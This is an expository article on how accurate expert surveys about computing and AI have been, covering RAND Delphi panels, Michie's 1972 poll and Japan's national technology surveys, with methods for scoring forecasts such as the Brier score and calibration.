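# How accurate large expert surveys about the future of computing and AI have been

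## What expert surveys ask and how their forecasts can be scored

Expert surveys of technology ask specialists when a development will come, how likely it is, or what it will do to society. The practice took shape in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, and *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) was an early example. Since then governments, research institutes and polling organisations have asked experts when machines would translate languages, how the internet would change daily life, and when computers would do every job as well as people. Many of the forecast dates have now passed, so those forecasts can be compared with what happened.

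In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list expert surveys among the main methods for estimating when AI will reach human level, and point out that the experts have no track record on that question. Nobody can have one before the event, but experts do have a record on earlier and smaller questions about technology. How useful that record is depends on what the survey organisers asked and how the forecasts are scored.

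### Canvassings, polls, Delphi surveys and tournaments

An expert canvassing is a survey that asks many invited experts about the future, without claiming that the respondents represent all experts. In the summer of 2018, Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and Elon University invited more than 10,000 experts and interested members of the public to take part in one on AI. Invitees could share the link, and some 985 people answered at least one question. Pew Research Center's *About this canvassing of experts* (2018) calls the exercise "nonscientific" and warns that the results are "not projectable to any population" beyond the respondents.

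A representative poll starts from random selection. For a poll of American adults in the autumn of the same year, Pew Research Center drew on a panel of randomly selected people and got answers from 10,683 of the 13,493 it approached, so it could publish a margin of sampling error. A canvassing has no such margin, however many people respond, because nobody drew its respondents from a defined population. But even a perfect random sample of computer scientists would show only what computer scientists believe, and they could all be wrong.

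A Delphi survey runs in two or more rounds. Respondents answer separately, see an anonymous statistical summary of the group's answers, and may then revise their own. In *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, Helmer-Hirschberg (1967; the Helmer of the 1964 study) described a version with four questionnaires, in which the organisers invited anyone whose answer lay outside the middle half of the group to defend or reconsider it. Answers are anonymous because in an open meeting the person who talks most tends to sway the others, whether or not that person knows most. Answers usually converge over the rounds, as Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, found in a series of trials at RAND. This convergence does not necessarily mean the forecasts are becoming more accurate, because seeing the group's median gives people a reason to move towards it even if it is not a better forecast.

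In a forecasting tournament, participants give probabilities on questions with closing dates and exact rules, and the organisers rank them by accuracy. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes one that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2013, in which five research programmes competed on more than 200 questions, from oil prices to clashes in the East China Sea. The paper argues for the format because requiring a number and a date makes wrong forecasts harder to excuse. Otherwise, "might happen" can mean any probability from 10% to 90%, and a forecaster can always say that an event will come eventually. The format works less well over long horizons because, as *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) acknowledges, feedback on accuracy comes slowly.

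Institutions run these surveys largely because they have nothing better. Khodyakov (2023) describes the consensus from a Delphi survey as a frequent substitute for empirical evidence where none exists. Governments have also had other aims. *Shaping the Future* (Cuhls, 2016) reports that Japan's government began its national technology surveys to form a common view of priorities and use it to guide industry. Cuhls therefore calls it "nonsense" to score such surveys as predictions, because a ministry that reads a forecast may fund the technology or drop it, and a topic that never came about may reflect a sensible decision. That is a fair defence of the surveys' usefulness, but the experts were asked to name years, and anyone who quotes those years is quoting a prediction.

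### A year, a probability, or agreement with a scenario

Whatever the format, experts end up giving a year, a probability, or a verdict on a described future.

A question that calls for a year typically names a milestone, meaning a specific event or ability, and asks by what year it has a 50% chance of having arrived. The middle answer in the group is the median date. If the median date is 2030, an arrival in 2025 or 2036 neither confirms nor refutes the forecast, because it gave only a 50% chance of arrival by 2030. Counting how many years early or late the milestone came, which is the obvious way to score the forecast, therefore doesn't show whether it was right.

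Median dates can only be tested as a set, in which about half should turn out too early and half too late. The set has to be large to limit the effect of luck. If ten milestones each have an even chance of arriving by their median dates, seven or more will do so about one time in six. With a hundred milestones, seventy or more will do so less than once in ten thousand times. Both figures assume that the milestones are independent, and in AI they are not. Dillon notes in *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, a study of the public forecasting website Metaculus, that a general speed-up would bring many of them forward together. Fifty AI milestones may therefore provide only as much evidence as a far smaller number of independent ones.

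Surveys that asked experts to name a year are often given a rougher score, the realisation rate, which is the share of topics that judges later consider fully or partly realised. It is easy to calculate, but on its own it doesn't show whether a topic was realised when the experts expected or how sure they were.

Some questions give experts a year and ask how likely the milestone is to be reached by then. In principle, the answers give the same information as a set of dates, but in practice similar experts answer the two wordings differently. Probabilities are the easiest answers to score, and most of the methods below apply to them.

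The scenario question is the hardest to score. In the 2018 canvassing, 63% of respondents chose the option that AI would leave most people better off by 2030, and the rest chose the option that it would not. Respondents were not asked for a probability, so the 63% does not show how likely any of them thought that outcome was.

The share of respondents who expect an outcome can differ greatly from the average probability they give it. If 78 of 100 experts give X a 55% chance and the other 22 give it 5%, a headline can truthfully say that "78% of respondents expect X". But the average probability is 44%, so on balance the group thinks X will probably not happen. If all 100 experts instead give X a 60% chance, then 100% of respondents expect X, yet none of them has made more than a modest error if it fails to happen. A scorer can use the share of respondents to check whether the majority picked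 the outcome that occurred, but scoring that share as a probability does not measure the accuracy of anything the experts said.

### The Brier score and calibration

The usual measure for probabilities is the Brier score. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, devised it at the US Weather Bureau and tried it on forecasts of rain. In its modern form, for *n* forecasts, it is

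B = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the stated probability of event *i*, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better: 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. A forecaster who gives 80% to an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If the event does not happen, the same forecast scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Answering 50% to everything scores 0.25 whatever happens, and Levermore (2023), who scored part of a 2016 survey of AI researchers, adds that picking probabilities at random would give about 0.33. (Brier's original version adds up the squared gaps for rain and for no rain, so his figures are double the modern ones.)

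The table gives the scores for four possible answers. Its last column is the average score when the event's true chance is 80%.

| Stated probability | Score if it happens | Score if it does not | Average at a true chance of 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. If that probability is 80%, exaggerating to 100% worsens the expected score exactly as much as hedging down to 60%. Brier wanted the score to have this property, and he wrote that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them is "fooling nobody but himself".

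A Brier score depends heavily on the questions. In Brier's worked example, it rained on three occasions out of ten. The actual forecasts scored about 0.10 in modern terms, while someone who couldn't tell the occasions apart and said 30% every time would have scored 0.21. If only one event in ten happens, a constant forecast of 10% scores 0.09. A survey full of unlikely milestones can therefore score well even if its respondents have little insight, and scores from surveys with different questions are not comparable.

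Calibration is a separate check. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 30% of the events they give a 30% chance happen, and likewise for every other probability. The forecasters in a longer series that Brier tabulated were not well calibrated. When they gave rain a chance of 80% or more, it rained about half the time. Good calibration is not enough by itself. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecast of 30% every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

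Checking calibration takes many questions, because each level of probability needs its own group of events. When Levermore sorted 32 milestones from the 2016 survey by the probability the experts had implied for early 2023, only seven fell between 50% and 89%. Only one was at 90% or above, which is too few to test whether events given that probability happen that often.

### Scoring before the dates are due

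Suppose that in 2020 a group of experts gave each of ten milestones a median date of 2030. By 2025, three have been reached, all of them early. The other seven have not, but they can't be late until 2030 has passed. Counting only the settled cases gives three early and none late, which could happen even if the experts' probabilities were exactly right.

Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, tested this with a simulation of 100,000 events and a hypothetical forecaster who knew the exact chance of each event by any date. Even this forecaster's probabilities seemed too low when Lehmann checked them before all the due dates had passed, but not once every date had passed. Lehmann then looked at 2,018 settled yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Of these, 35 (1.7%) had due dates still ahead and were in the data only because the event had already happened.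 Including them raised the frequency of events, relative to the forecasts, by about 1.5 percentage points.

The distortion can be much worse in a small set of long-range questions. Dillon found 41 Metaculus questions about when some development in AI would happen. Seven had resolved, six of them early, and those seven alone would strongly suggest that forecasters had underestimated AI. But across all 41 questions, forecasters had given five developments at least a 75% chance of happening by that time, and only two of the five had happened. This suggests, if anything, that forecasters had overestimated AI, though five questions are very few and Metaculus may have resolved one of the three misses incorrectly.

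Lehmann recommends scoring only forecasts whose due dates have passed and leaving out the rest, even where the outcome is known. If respondents gave several dates for each milestone, a scorer can also choose a cut-off date and work out the probability their answers implied that each milestone would arrive by then, whether or not it did. Levermore did this with the 2016 survey, whose respondents had named the years by which each task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being achieved. His method was coarse because he counted a forecast as 10% whenever the cut-off fell between the 10% and 50% years, which made the experts look more cautious than they were.

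### Two yardsticks

A Brier score shows whether the experts added anything only when compared with the score of a forecast that anybody could have made. One such forecast is that nothing changes, so a price stays where it is and an event that has never happened does not happen. Another is that the trend continues, so a figure that rose from 10 to 12 over the past two years reaches 14 in two more.

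Both yardsticks are harder to beat than they sound. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, some of them specialists and others generalists with strong forecasting records. On the 38 questions with known outcomes, individual forecasters failed to beat either yardstick, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur or quantities that moved slowly. Both yardsticks fail when a trend breaks, and most people want experts to warn them of such breaks. A survey whose questions include few of them is a poor test of whether experts can predict them.

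### Capability and adoption

It also matters whether a forecast is about capability, meaning what a technology will be able to do, or adoption, meaning how widely people will use it. Sarma and colleagues separate the two and add a third stage, the effect on society. In their example, a researcher expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist expects no major effect on work until 2045, and both may be right. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software can spread much faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months.

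Feasibility and adoption forecasts also pose different problems for scoring. The 2016 survey asked when tasks would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do them within a year if it chose to, which outsiders cannot observe. Levermore counted only public achievements, so he thought his count was probably too low. Dillon found that results on some tasks had improved less than forecasters expected, apparently because nobody had tried. Adoption is easier to check because there are usually figures for sales or users. But it depends on prices, laws and habits, about which computer scientists may know no more than anyone else, so even those who are right about what a machine will do can be decades off about when people will use it.

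## The first surveys on computers and AI, 1964 to 1973

The earliest surveys to predict dates for developments in computing mixed forecasts of what computers would be able to do with forecasts of their adoption in a single list. RAND's panels made such forecasts in 1963 and 1964, and two surveys on AI followed in 1972 and 1973. Most of the dates they predicted have now passed.

### The RAND automation panel

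In 1963 Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 responded. Just over half belonged to RAND, as staff (35) or consultants (7). Most were engineers, physical scientists, mathematicians or economists, but five were writers, and the outside participants included Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke. The breakdown by profession has no entry for computer scientists, because the field barely existed at the time.

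Gordon and Helmer divided the respondents into six panels, on subjects from population to weapons. The automation panel, which dealt with most of the computing items, returned only 10, 10, 15 and 19 questionnaires in the four rounds. The participation figures in the appendix imply that 26 people took part in all, but only four answered all four questionnaires and eleven answered just one. Some of the 26 were volunteers from other panels, because everyone received all six sets of questions and could answer any of them.

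The panel drew up its own list of developments in the first round. In the second, each member spread 100 percentage points over a series of future periods for each development. Gordon and Helmer found the year by which each member's total reached 50% and took the median of those years across the panel. In later rounds, they sent the disputed items back to the panel, some of them reworded.

Rewording an item could turn it into a different question. One item began as "computing machines becoming the most significant intelligence on earth", and the upper quartile of the answers was "never". Gordon and Helmer replaced it with a machine that "comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150". The median answer was then 1995, and the middle half ran from 1985 to 2025. For the last round they added that "comprehends" meant only the ability to answer questions printed in English, possibly with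 diagrams. The median moved to 1990, and the middle half narrowed to 1984–2000.

They offered this as an example of how sharper wording can bring a panel together. It may also be an example of a panel converging on the wrong answer. Chatbots could handle the verbal parts of such tests by 2023, while puzzles with diagrams gave them trouble for longer, so 2025 is a reasonable estimate for the whole task. In the third round a quarter of the answers were 2025 or later. By the fourth, the upper quartile had come down to 2000. (Some of the shift may be due to new members or to the added explanation.)

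Gordon and Helmer thought that many of their questions, "perhaps even a majority", were ambiguous, and they admitted having asked for the exact date of things that could only come gradually. One respondent complained that people who agreed about all the technology could still give answers at opposite ends of the range because they had read a question differently. Nobody could date one item on the automation list, "education becoming a respectable leisure pastime".

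### Forecast dates and actual dates

Gordon and Helmer charted the events in order of their median dates and printed some of the dates in the text. An event charted between two events with printed dates must have a median between those dates. For example, the automation panel expected full tracking of aircraft by 1974 and automatic decision-making in management by 1979, so the nine events between them have medians from 1974 to 1979.

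The table uses these ranges where there is no printed date. The arrival dates are best estimates from the general history of each technology, and some could easily be a few years off. They refer to the first public working example, or to common use where the wording requires it.

| Item | Median forecast | Best estimate of arrival | Error in years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Central data store with wide access for searching | 1975–1983 | 1972, commercial online databases | 3 to 11 early |
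| Computer search of legal information | 1974–1979 | 1973 | 1 to 6 early |
| Direct link from shops to banks for payments | 1974–1979 | 1974, first shop terminals | 0 to 5 early |
| Air traffic control that tracks all aircraft | 1974 | About 1975, for US airliners | About 1 late |
| Automated rapid transit | 1974–1979 | 1975–1981, first driverless lines | 4 early to 7 late |
| Automatic libraries that find and copy material | 1974–1979 | About 1995, for general research | 16 to 21 late |
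| Automatic translation with correct grammar | 1974–1979 | About 2016, between major languages | 37 to 42 late |
| Machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | About 2025 | About 35 late |
| Widespread robot services, including housework | 1979–1990 | Not by late 2026 | At least 36 late |
| Higher intelligence through a direct link between brain and computer | 2010 | Not by late 2026 | At least 16 late |
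| Automated interpretation of medical symptoms | 1979–1990 | Too loose: anywhere from the 1970s to the 2020s | – |
| Automated highways and adaptive car autopilots | 1990–2010 | Too loose: driverless taxis in 2020, automated highways not yet | – |

All the items come from the automation panel except the central data store, which comes from the science panel. The science panel also expected the link between brain and computer in 2020, ten years later than the automation panel did.

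Of the ten items with a date, six came late or still haven't come, three came early or on time, and one could count either way. Luck alone could easily produce that split among ten median dates. But the errors differ greatly by subject. The first five items involve storing records, searching them, passing them between machines, or controlling vehicles on fixed or monitored routes. The panels were within about a decade on all of these, and sometimes too cautious. The translation, IQ and robot items needed a machine to handle language, solve unfamiliar problems or work in an ordinary room, and those forecasts were off by 35 years or more.

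Libraries fall in between. Computers could search and print text in the 1970s, but somebody had to digitize the journals and settle the rights. Similarly, the shop terminals first appeared in 1974, but most shops didn't have one until the 1980s or later. The item would look late if the panel meant common use, but the wording is unclear about whether it meant that or first appearance.

The late errors are also much larger than the early ones, partly because an event forecast in 1964 for 1979 could happen at most 15 years early but any number of years late. A fairer test uses the panels' confidence. For many items, Gordon and Helmer also asked for the year by which the respondent was 90% sure the event would have happened. This year was typically 1.8 times as far away as the 50% year, with a range from 1.6 to 2.0.

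If that ratio held for the IQ item, the panel was 90% sure of such a machine by about 2011, or by 2016 at the top of the range. The 90% dates would have been no later than 1994 for grammatical translation and no later than 2016 for household robots. All three forecasts missed these dates, and the library forecast probably missed its own by a year or so. Well-calibrated panels would miss about one in ten of their 90% dates, so four misses is a poor result. However, the four forecasts are hardly independent, and the table covers only some of the panels' items.

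How accurate a forecast looks also depends on how loosely it was worded. One of the science panel's items was just "automated language translators", with a median between 1971 and 1975. The US Air Force was already using a crude system for Russian in the 1960s, so a generous scorer could call that forecast correct or even too late. The automation panel's version required correct grammar, and by that standard the experts were about forty years too early.

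The panel was more pessimistic about the effects of automation than events justified, at least for the rest of the century. Almost everyone on it regarded unemployment from automation as a very serious problem, and a third expected social upheaval. The panel also expected automation of offices and services to displace 25% of the workforce, with a median date between 1974 and 1979. Computers changed office work enormously, but American unemployment was only about 4% at the end of the 1990s. The 25% forecast can't be clearly scored, because "displacement" might mean losing a job or just moving to another.

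By the later 1970s some people had become disenchanted with such studies. *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, a 1977 paper that looks back on the RAND work, concedes that forecasts are often inaccurate but argues that they help planners separate uncertainty that nobody can remove from uncertainty that better information would reduce. The 1964 results only partly support this. For the link between brain and computer, the middle half of the automation panel's answers ran from 1985 to 2600, which was a fair warning that the date was very uncertain. But the final range for the IQ machine was only 16 years wide, so a planner would have taken it for one of the safer forecasts.

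### Why language and robots took longer

*Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973), published nine years after the RAND report, helps to explain these errors. Michie, who worked on machine intelligence at Edinburgh, called language interpretation the graveyard of many well-funded translation projects. He blamed the assumption that a machine could translate a text without understanding its subject.

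He illustrated the point with two sentences from the computer scientist Terry Winograd. In both, city councilmen refuse some women a permit for a demonstration, in one because "they" feared violence and in the other because "they" advocated revolution. A reader sees at once that the first "they" means the councilmen and the second means the women, but working this out takes some knowledge of politics and how people behave, because the grammar doesn't show it. A translation program that has to choose between a masculine and a feminine pronoun needs the same knowledge, so "correct grammar" is a much harder requirement than the RAND panel seems to have realised.

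Michie thought robotics even more deceptive. He argued that people think finding their way around and handling objects is easy because they have practised all their lives and become grandmasters at it. In chess, even an amateur can see that the masters are doing something difficult. He thought walking to the tobacconist's and back would be harder for a machine than guiding Apollo to the Moon was for a computer. Engineers could describe the spacecraft's world with a few equations and write routines for all the likely situations, but no programmer can list everything that might happen on the way to the shop, such as finding the front door locked or the stairs blocked.

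The best robots of the time support his view. A system at Stanford could assemble a car's water pump from two main pieces, a gasket and six screws, using mechanical feedback and no vision. That was impressive in a laboratory but very far from the robot sewer inspectors and household servants that the RAND panel had expected by 1990 at the latest.

It would be unfair to hold all of this against the panel, since Michie was writing after a decade of failed projects. But forecasters who judge a task by how hard it feels to a person will tend to be roughly right or too cautious about records and calculation, and to predict sight, speech and movement much too early. The table fits this pattern, although ten items are not enough to establish it.

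### Products and automatic factories

Another survey from 1973, *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues), was a Delphi study of when particular AI products would appear. Two of the four researchers worked at Lockheed's research laboratory and two at the Stanford Research Institute, both of which were close to the technology. In the summer of 1974, the same four published an article titled "Intelligent machines are on the way" in IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of an engineers' association.

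Forecasts about products are easier to check than forecasts about intelligence, because a product leaves evidence such as a launch date and customers. But it can still be unclear what counts as the product. A medical program that works in one hospital for one group of diseases might or might not count as an automated diagnostician, and the choice could move its arrival date by decades. Forecasters also have to guess whether anyone will pay for the product.

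Manufacturing experts also made forecasts in this period. Baudin (2020), in *A 1975 Technology Forecast*, quotes a conference paper on a Delphi-type study by an international association of production engineers. The experts reached good consensus on 94 events, 24 of which pointed to automatic factories run by computer well before the end of the century. They expected software for automating and optimising every step in making a part to be widely used by 1980. Their median forecast for fully automatic control of complete plants was 1985.

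Neither happened on time. Computers did take over much of the design work and the control of individual machines, but most factories still needed people in 2000 and still need them now. The 1985 forecast was badly wrong about manufacturing as a whole, though it arguably came true some years late in a few plants that run for long periods with nobody on the floor. It was in some ways a worse miss than RAND's forecast of household robots, because the people surveyed were experts on factories, agreed with one another, and were looking only about ten years ahead.

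### Michie's poll and the fifty-year answer

Michie's article also reported a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. They estimated how many years it would take to develop a "computing system exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". The article doesn't define that level or explain who chose the respondents. Michie may not have run the poll himself, according to *Michie Survey*, a summary by AI Impacts, a group that collects evidence about the future of AI. Michie wrote that an objective basis for predicting the rate of progress was "lacking at present", so one could only record samples of opinion.

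According to AI Impacts' summary, most respondents split roughly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years. Respondents were also asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called the risk "negligible", most of the others called it "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming". These answers can't be scored for accuracy because they included no dates or probabilities.

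The respondents who expected human-level AI within twenty years had been proved wrong by 1992, but they were a minority. Their optimism was similar to that of the RAND panel, which expected its IQ machine in 26 years. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, used the poll to question the common belief that early AI researchers were absurdly optimistic, and pointed out that almost three quarters of the answers had still not been shown wrong.

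The respondents who answered fifty years were also wrong if they meant it as a deadline, because no computer had the general intelligence of an adult by 2022. Together with the twenty-year group, they made up about two thirds of the poll. The rest answered more than fifty years and were right, but that answer was easy to get right because it covered any date after 2022.

The group's answer looks better when read as a median date. About a third of the respondents fell on either side of the middle answer, which was fifty years, or 2022, and a median date isn't refuted just because the milestone hadn't been reached by then. By late 2026 AI systems could do a wide range of intellectual work better than most adults but still failed at some things that adults do routinely, and whether they had reached "adult human level" depended largely on the definition. The fifty-year answer may therefore turn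 out to be only a few years early. None of the 1964 forecasts about language, reasoning or robots came that close.

It is hard to say why the 1972 group did better. They were specialists, whereas the RAND panel was mixed, but they had also seen machine translation fail between the two surveys, and that alone could have made them more cautious. The answer options may have helped too. The survey offered nothing between 20 and 50 years, so someone who thought 30 years too short and 100 too long had little choice but to tick 50. Some may have chosen 50 years just to mean that it would not happen during their careers.

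A single event can't show that a group was well calibrated, and the experts don't seem to have foreseen how AI would get there. Michie was sure that only systems with knowledge of their subject could solve translation, and the programs he admired got that knowledge from carefully designed rules and descriptions. The systems that finally translated well learned what they needed from enormous quantities of text. Michie did call learning general rules from examples the most interesting ability, and the one researchers understood least. Still, people who expected a different route to human-level AI could hardly have known how long the actual one would take, so a good part of the fifty-year answer's accuracy was probably luck.

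## Japan's national technology surveys since 1971

In 1971, Japan's government began a survey similar to Gordon and Helmer's. They ran theirs only once, but Japan has repeated its survey about every five years and has also asked experts to judge which of the old forecasts came true. No other country has an unbroken series of this kind, according to *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011).

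The first survey had 644 topics, looked ahead to 2000 and drew 2,482 responses. The fifth, published in 1992, had 1,149 topics in 16 fields. The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), a government research institute, has run the surveys since the fifth. NISTEP's *The 5th Technology Forecast Survey* reports that 2,781 of the 3,334 people approached answered the first round, and 2,385 of those answered the second. Companies employed 37% of them and universities 36%. Later surveys have been of similar size. The eleventh, in 2019, put 702 topics to about 5,300 experts, and the twelfth looks ahead to 2055.

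Committees of specialists write the topics as short statements, such as "Development of an HIV vaccine". Respondents rate each topic's importance, estimate when it will be achieved and name the main obstacles. They answer twice, as is usual in a Delphi survey, and the forecast year is the median of the second-round answers. Yokoo and Koshiba found in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight* that the tenth survey's second round moved the forecast two or three years later for about a fifth of the topics.

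By the eighth survey, in 2005, a topic could have two dates, one for when the technology would work and one for when society would be using it. In the ninth, the experts expected cheap, large thin-film solar cells with an efficiency of 20% to work somewhere in the world by 2019 and to be in use in Japan by 2027. The early surveys had only one date per topic, so the same list could mix forecasts of when a technology would work with forecasts of when it would be in use, as RAND's had.

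### About 70% realised

In December 2009 the twelve panels that had prepared the ninth survey judged the topics of the first five surveys. They agreed on whether each topic had been realised, partly realised or not realised. According to Yokoo's original Japanese article (2010), a topic counted as partly realised if only some of what it described had come about, or if all of it had come about on one reading of the wording but not on another.

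About 70% of the topics were realised at least in part. This share was high for topics on the environment, health and the life sciences, and low for energy and transport. A high share of information and communications topics were fully realised. Topics were realised more often if they had early forecast years or were rated important, although some computing topics were realised despite low importance ratings.

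Technical difficulty was the most common reason for failure, and in medicine and health it accounted for more than three quarters of the unrealised topics. Cost also mattered in energy, transport, construction and space. Communications was unusual in that the panels attributed about 30% of its unrealised topics in the fourth and fifth surveys to other technologies meeting the same need first.

Yokoo takes the 70% as a sign that the surveys are reasonably reliable, but the figure is hard to interpret because there is nothing to compare it with. The committees picked topics they thought both desirable and possible within thirty years, and a large share of these would probably come about eventually whatever dates the respondents gave. The judges were also insiders, specialists assessing their own fields for the institute that runs the surveys. *Validity of foresight derived from the evaluation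 of past activities in Japan* (Yokoo and Okuwada, 2012) brought these evaluations into the academic literature.

Cuhls argued that a government survey might also help make some of its own forecasts come true. But she reported that Japanese policymakers had lost faith in the surveys by the mid-2010s and that, according to one criticism, they did not know about them at all.

For online services, some direct evidence suggests that the ministries did not bring about the internet by following the survey. In 1971, experts forecast worldwide online reservations. Kishimoto, Yokoo and Tomizawa (2015) searched a database of the policies in Japan's science and technology white papers to see what the government had done before the internet arrived. Information technology first had an explicit place in science policy between 1982 and 1985, and they found no policy that mentioned the internet until the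 second half of the 1990s. Earlier research at government laboratories may well have helped bring the internet about.

### Why full realisation fell

The 70% figure combines topics that were between about 18 and 40 years old when the panels judged them. *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011), by Japan's Institute for Future Technology, instead compared each survey about twenty years after it was done. It also sorted the topics by how far ahead the experts had placed them. The last column shows the share of topics that the experts had forecast to happen within roughly ten years.

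| Survey (published) | Year of evaluation | Realised | Partly realised | Not realised | Short-range topics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First (1971) | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% | 24% |
| Second (1977) | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% | 32% |
| Third (1982) | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% | 27% |
| Fourth (1987) | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% | 13% |
| Fifth (1992) | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% | 2% |

The first row is not comparable with the last, so the fall of almost two thirds in full realisation does not by itself show that the experts' foresight declined. According to NISTEP's report on the fifth survey, the evaluators of the first survey judged only 530 of its 644 topics. They included topics with forecast years before 1991, and later ones only if they had already come about. (This also suggests that the evaluation took place in about 1991, not 1989.) The 114 topics they left out were therefore not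 yet due and had not happened.

This is the bias that Lehmann warned about. The evaluation of the fifth survey did include topics that were not yet due. If the 114 missing topics are counted as unrealised, the first survey's full realisation rate drops from 28% to about 23%, and its total including partial realisation drops from 64% to about 53%. On that basis the fifth survey did better overall, with a total of 68%, though the judges rated a smaller share of its topics as fully realised.

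The mix of topics changed too. Short-range topics made up about a quarter to a third of the first three surveys and almost none of the fifth. If half of the short-range topics and 9% of the others were fully realised within twenty years in every survey, the five surveys would have rates of 19%, 22%, 20%, 14% and 10%. The actual rates were 23% (after the correction), 21%, 20%, 16% and 10%. The changing mix could therefore explain the decline even if the experts became no worse at forecasting, but the close fit does not prove that it does, because two freely chosen rates can fit five numbers without being right.

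The institute also cites a change in the kinds of topic surveyed. Topics about explaining a phenomenon rose from 1% to 6% of the total, and those about widespread use rose from 19% to 27%. Widespread use depends on social conditions and is hard to judge, so these topics are often rated "partly realised". However, the shift in topics was too small to explain much. Even if no topic of either kind had ever counted as fully realised, the shift would have lowered the rate only from 28% to about 23%.

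Two other explanations are harder to test. Technology may have advanced more slowly after 1990 in the fields the surveys covered, or the judges may have become stricter. A different group judged each survey at the twenty-year mark, so the figures don't show which of these happened. The 2009 panels judged all five surveys together, but that gave the oldest topics twice as long to come about as the newest.

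In slides from December 2018, NISTEP notes that topics with fairly early forecast years had come to dominate the recent surveys. If the topic-mix explanation is right, the rate of full realisation should rise again as those surveys reach twenty years old.

### The later evaluation

*Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2022) describes the next evaluation, which the Institute for Future Technology carried out for NISTEP. The evaluation covered 1,596 topics: 1,065 from the seventh survey (2001), 384 that had appeared only in the sixth (1997), and 147 from the fifth that the 2009 panels had judged unrealised and that did not appear again.

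The method was more demanding than before. The evaluators first searched press releases and news reports for evidence that each topic had been realised. If this was inconclusive, they sent an online questionnaire to NISTEP's network of experts. Specialists in each field then reviewed the verdicts in meetings and interviews. For each unrealised topic, they had to say whether the cause was a technical, social or financial problem, a rival technology, a lack of demand or something else.

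About 70% were again realised or partly realised. This figure includes the 147 topics left over from the fifth survey, which had already failed once. Depending on how many of them had come about by then, the rate for the sixth and seventh surveys alone could be from about 67% to 77%. That range is close to the earlier result, which suggests that the 70% did not depend on one lenient set of panels. In August 2023, NISTEP published its own report on the surveys' topics after twenty years, *Evaluation of long-term perspectives on S&T* (Kurogi and Yokoo, 2023).

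### Realised, but not necessarily on time

These rates don't measure whether the experts got the dates right. The judges asked only whether a topic had been realised by the time of the evaluation. In a 1992 evaluation, a topic forecast for 1980 counted as realised whether it arrived in 1980 or 1991. Kishimoto and colleagues state explicitly that the forecast year was not considered, and Yokoo explains that the panels did not compare the years because it is often hard to establish when something was realised.

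The verdicts still contain some information about dates. A topic was late if it was unrealised after its forecast year, and early if it was realised before that year. The timing is unknown only for topics that were both due and realised by the evaluation, but unfortunately there are many of these.

The experts repeatedly pushed back the expected dates for some topics. In 1977 they expected that by 1993 there would be a practical way to prevent cancer from spreading. The date moved later in each new survey, and the ninth put the technique in 2023 and its general use in 2032, so it was always roughly 15 to 20 years away. The expected date for city-wide traffic control also moved, from 1983 in the first survey to 2003 in the fifth.

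Other topics were realised earlier than forecast. Across the first five surveys, 20% to 30% of the topics with forecast years after the evaluation had already been at least partly realised. In the fifth survey's life science section, 46 topics had forecast years of 2010 or later, and the panels judged that 29 of them had been at least partly realised by the end of 2009. In energy and in space, only one or two had. If partial realisation counts, the experts appear to have been too cautious about life science but not about energy or space.

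The accuracy of the forecasts depends on whether partly realised topics count. About 80% of the fifth survey's topics had forecast years from 2001 to 2010, so most had reached their median date by the end of 2009. If the dates were well calibrated, roughly half of all the topics should have been realised by then. The panels found 10% fully realised, which would make the experts far too optimistic, but 68% at least partly realised, which would make them somewhat too pessimistic.

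Yokoo gives one case where the dates are clear. In 1971 the experts expected scientists to clone laboratory animals from ordinary body cells by 2000, and Dolly the sheep was announced in February 1997. That forecast was good, but the sixth survey, answered just before the announcement, put the cloning of livestock from body cells in 2015. In the Japanese wording, the question was about practical use, which is more than a first success, so the miss is smaller than it seems. Even so, the later forecast was no more accurate than the one made a quarter of a century earlier. Yokoo attributes this to the use of a median, which hides the few respondents who see a breakthrough coming.

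### Six computing topics

The table gives the forecast, arrival date and verdict for each of six topics. The arrival dates are best estimates, as in the table for the RAND panels, and do not come from NISTEP.

| Topic | Survey | Forecast year | Verdict | Best estimate of arrival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct access to overseas databanks | First (1971) | 1987 | Realised by 1992 | Early 1980s |
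| Practical programming by voice | Second (1977) | 1996 | Not realised: low demand | About 2025 |
| Digital telephone network (ISDN) linking almost every country | Fifth (1992) | 2004 | Not realised: rival technology | Never |
| Fast development of large, error-free software | Fifth (1992) | 2009 | Not realised: technical difficulty | Not by late 2026 |
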